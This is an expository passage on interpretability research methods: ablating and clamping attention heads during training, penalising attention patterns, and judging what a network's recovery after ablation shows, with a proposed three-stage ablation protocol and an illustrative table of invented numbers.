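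Early checkpoints can mislead in the other direction too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that many of the heads with the largest effects at early checkpoints direct every token's attention to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Excluding heads that already attended most to the first token was not enough, because some heads were still developing this pattern. The study therefore discarded any head whose attention to the first token increased for every query between the two checkpoints being compared.

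*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected the head whose mean ablation most weakened the mature model's preference for the right name over a repeated one, then traced that head back through training. This is a sensible way to find out when a mature mechanism appeared, but it can't find heads that were important earlier and have since been replaced. Finding those requires ranking the heads separately at each checkpoint.

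Head labels may not carry over to a retrained network. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that retrained checkpoints could still perform a recall task after the heads previously identified as critical were ablated, apparently because equivalent circuits had formed from other heads.

### Holding a component off while the network learns

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network needs a component for learning by clamping activations from the first training step onwards. They call this method "artificial optogenetics".

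The networks had two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contained two images, each followed by its label, and then another copy of one of the images, whose label the network had to give. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the network had to read them from the current input. It did this with induction heads in the second layer, which find the image's earlier appearance and copy the label that followed it. The induction heads depend on first-layer heads that record, for each token, which one came before it.

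In the trained network, ablating any one of the eight second-layer heads had almost no effect, except that ablating head 3 reduced accuracy from 99.99% to about 98%. Accuracy was also about 98% with only head 3 left on. The heads were therefore highly redundant, but they might all have been needed during training.

Singh and colleagues trained eight new networks from the same starting weights, each with only one second-layer head switched on. All eight learned the task almost perfectly, though later than the full network. No particular second-layer head was therefore necessary for learning, but having several made learning faster. The induction mechanism still needs at least one second-layer head, because an induction head must read from an earlier layer.

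The same networks show how a contribution can disappear during training. Singh and colleagues cut the direct route from the first-layer heads to the output but kept the information those heads supplied to the second layer. This lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points in the finished network, but at earlier checkpoints the direct route had helped reduce the loss.

### Clamping a component in its finished state

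Singh and colleagues also clamped parts of the circuit to the state they should have after training. This tests what delays learning. They illustrate the idea with a model that must learn three quantities whose product matches a target. In the simplest version, with a target of 1,

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

and each training step changes a in proportion to

(1 − abc) × bc

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this is about 0.01, so a barely changes. If b and c are clamped at their final value of 1, it is 0.9, and a learns about 90 times as fast. Increasing any one quantity barely reduces the loss until the others have grown, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

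The real network behaved similarly. Its loss dropped suddenly, over about 200,000 training iterations. Giving the network a perfect pattern of attention to the previous token hardly changed the shape of the loss curve. Supplying the whole first-layer computation shortened the drop to about 75,000 iterations. When Singh and colleagues supplied everything needed to find the match, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss declined smoothly. They conclude that the first-layer computation, the matching and the copying have to develop together.

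These experiments identify bottlenecks in learning, but they don't rule out that the network could have learned by another route. Testing for another route requires clamping a component off, as in the runs with a single second-layer head.

### Penalising a type of head

In larger networks it is hard to clamp a type of head from the start, because nobody knows in advance which heads will specialise. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, instead penalised the attention pattern they wanted to prevent:

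training loss = usual loss + λ × total attention along the unwanted pattern

Language models become worse at predicting people's reading times after a certain point in training. This point tends to coincide with the appearance of induction heads and of heads that track grammatical relations. If those heads cause the decline, ablating them should improve the predictions.

One study ablated attention heads one at a time in five models at five checkpoints, and computed 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and how much ablating it helped. One correlation in Pythia-70M was 0.7, but those in the GPT-2 models were often negative. None of the 200 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

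Penalising the patterns throughout training had a clearer effect. In two-layer GPT-2 models, suppressing the grammatical pattern generally led to better predictions of reading times by the end of training, while suppressing the induction pattern gave mixed results. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, so ablating a head later doesn't undo the harm.

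That would be a good example of a component that matters more for learning than for current behaviour, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The checkpoint experiment removed one head at a time, while the penalty acted on every head at once. Redundancy among the heads could produce the same contrast without any effect on later learning. Ablating all the specialised heads together at each checkpoint would help separate the two explanations.

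### A three-stage experiment for networks

In the mouse experiment described earlier, researchers silenced the visual cortex briefly, then persistently, then briefly again, to see whether the animals returned to using it. The following adaptation to networks is a proposal, not an established protocol.

1. *Brief ablation.* Freeze the trained network, ablate the component on test inputs, record how far the behaviour falls, and restore the component.
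2. *Lasting ablation.* Hold the component at the same replacement value while training the network further. Stop when the behaviour recovers or at a limit set in advance.
3. *Return.* Switch the component back on and test the network at once. Then train it for a fixed number of steps with the component on.
4. *Second brief ablation.* Freeze the network again and repeat the first test.

The mice needed no separate return stage, because they could start using the visual cortex again during trials without light. A network needs one because, by the end of the lasting ablation, it has learned to work without the component. Ablating the component again immediately would only reproduce the last measurement.

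The component's own weights also need to stay fixed during the second step. If they change, the researcher will be restoring a different component from the one removed. Even if they stay fixed, switching the component back on may hurt performance at first, because the rest of the network has adapted to its absence.

If the second brief ablation does as much damage as the first, the network has gone back to relying on the component despite having learned an alternative. A small effect is harder to interpret. Once the network does the task well without the component, the loss is low, so training puts little pressure on the network to change back. A small effect therefore would not show that the component's role was merely permissive, because it might have been the network's main source of information before the experiment. Training a second copy of the network for the same total number of steps,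 without any lasting ablation, would show whether the network's dependence on the component would have changed anyway.

### What recovery can show

If a network loses a component and recovers the behaviour after retraining, the component is replaceable. This refutes the claim that no version of the network could work without it, but it doesn't show that the original network wasn't using it. If someone deleted every learned weight and the behaviour returned after retraining from random values, nobody would conclude that the original network hadn't been using its weights.

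The speed of recovery is more informative, provided there is something to compare it with. The numbers below are invented, and "recovered" means reaching 90% accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy at the start | Steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, with the same extra training | 92% | 0 |
| Target component ablated | 40% | 500 |
| Random components ablated, with equal initial damage | 40% | 450 |
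| Trained from scratch with the target component off | 5% | 50,000 |

Recovery took 500 steps, 1% as long as learning from scratch, so most of what the behaviour requires must have survived the ablation. The target component was also about as easy to replace as the random ones. If recovery had taken 20,000 steps, the target component would probably have held something the network had to relearn.

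The intact network also gets the extra training, to measure ordinary improvement. If its score rises from 92% to 96%, a damaged network that returns to 92% has not fully caught up. This comparison matters for results like those of Lo and colleagues, in which DistilGPT2 ended above its original score.

Random ablations show how quickly the network recovers from damage in general. It is better to match them to the targeted ablation in initial damage as well as number of components, because a network that is barely harmed has little to recover from, which can make the comparison misleading.

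The network trained from scratch should also have the target component disabled throughout training, so that it has the same capacity as the ablated network. This run also tests whether the component is needed for learning. If the network never learns the behaviour, the ablated network might have failed to recover because of its reduced capacity. Training another network from scratch with random components disabled could check this.

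All the runs need to use the same data, learning rate and frozen layers, and to be tested frequently near the start. Meyes and colleagues report recovery after a whole epoch, or 1.2 million images, and Lo and colleagues report their first retrained scores after two epochs. These intervals are too long to show whether a network needed a small adjustment or relearned much of the task.

The choice of training data can help distinguish these cases. If the behaviour returns after training on text that contains no examples of it, the network probably still had the necessary information and only needed to readjust. If it returns only after training on examples of the behaviour, the network may have relearned it. The first result would be more worrying for a developer who has tried to remove a dangerous capability, because ordinary further training could restore it by accident.
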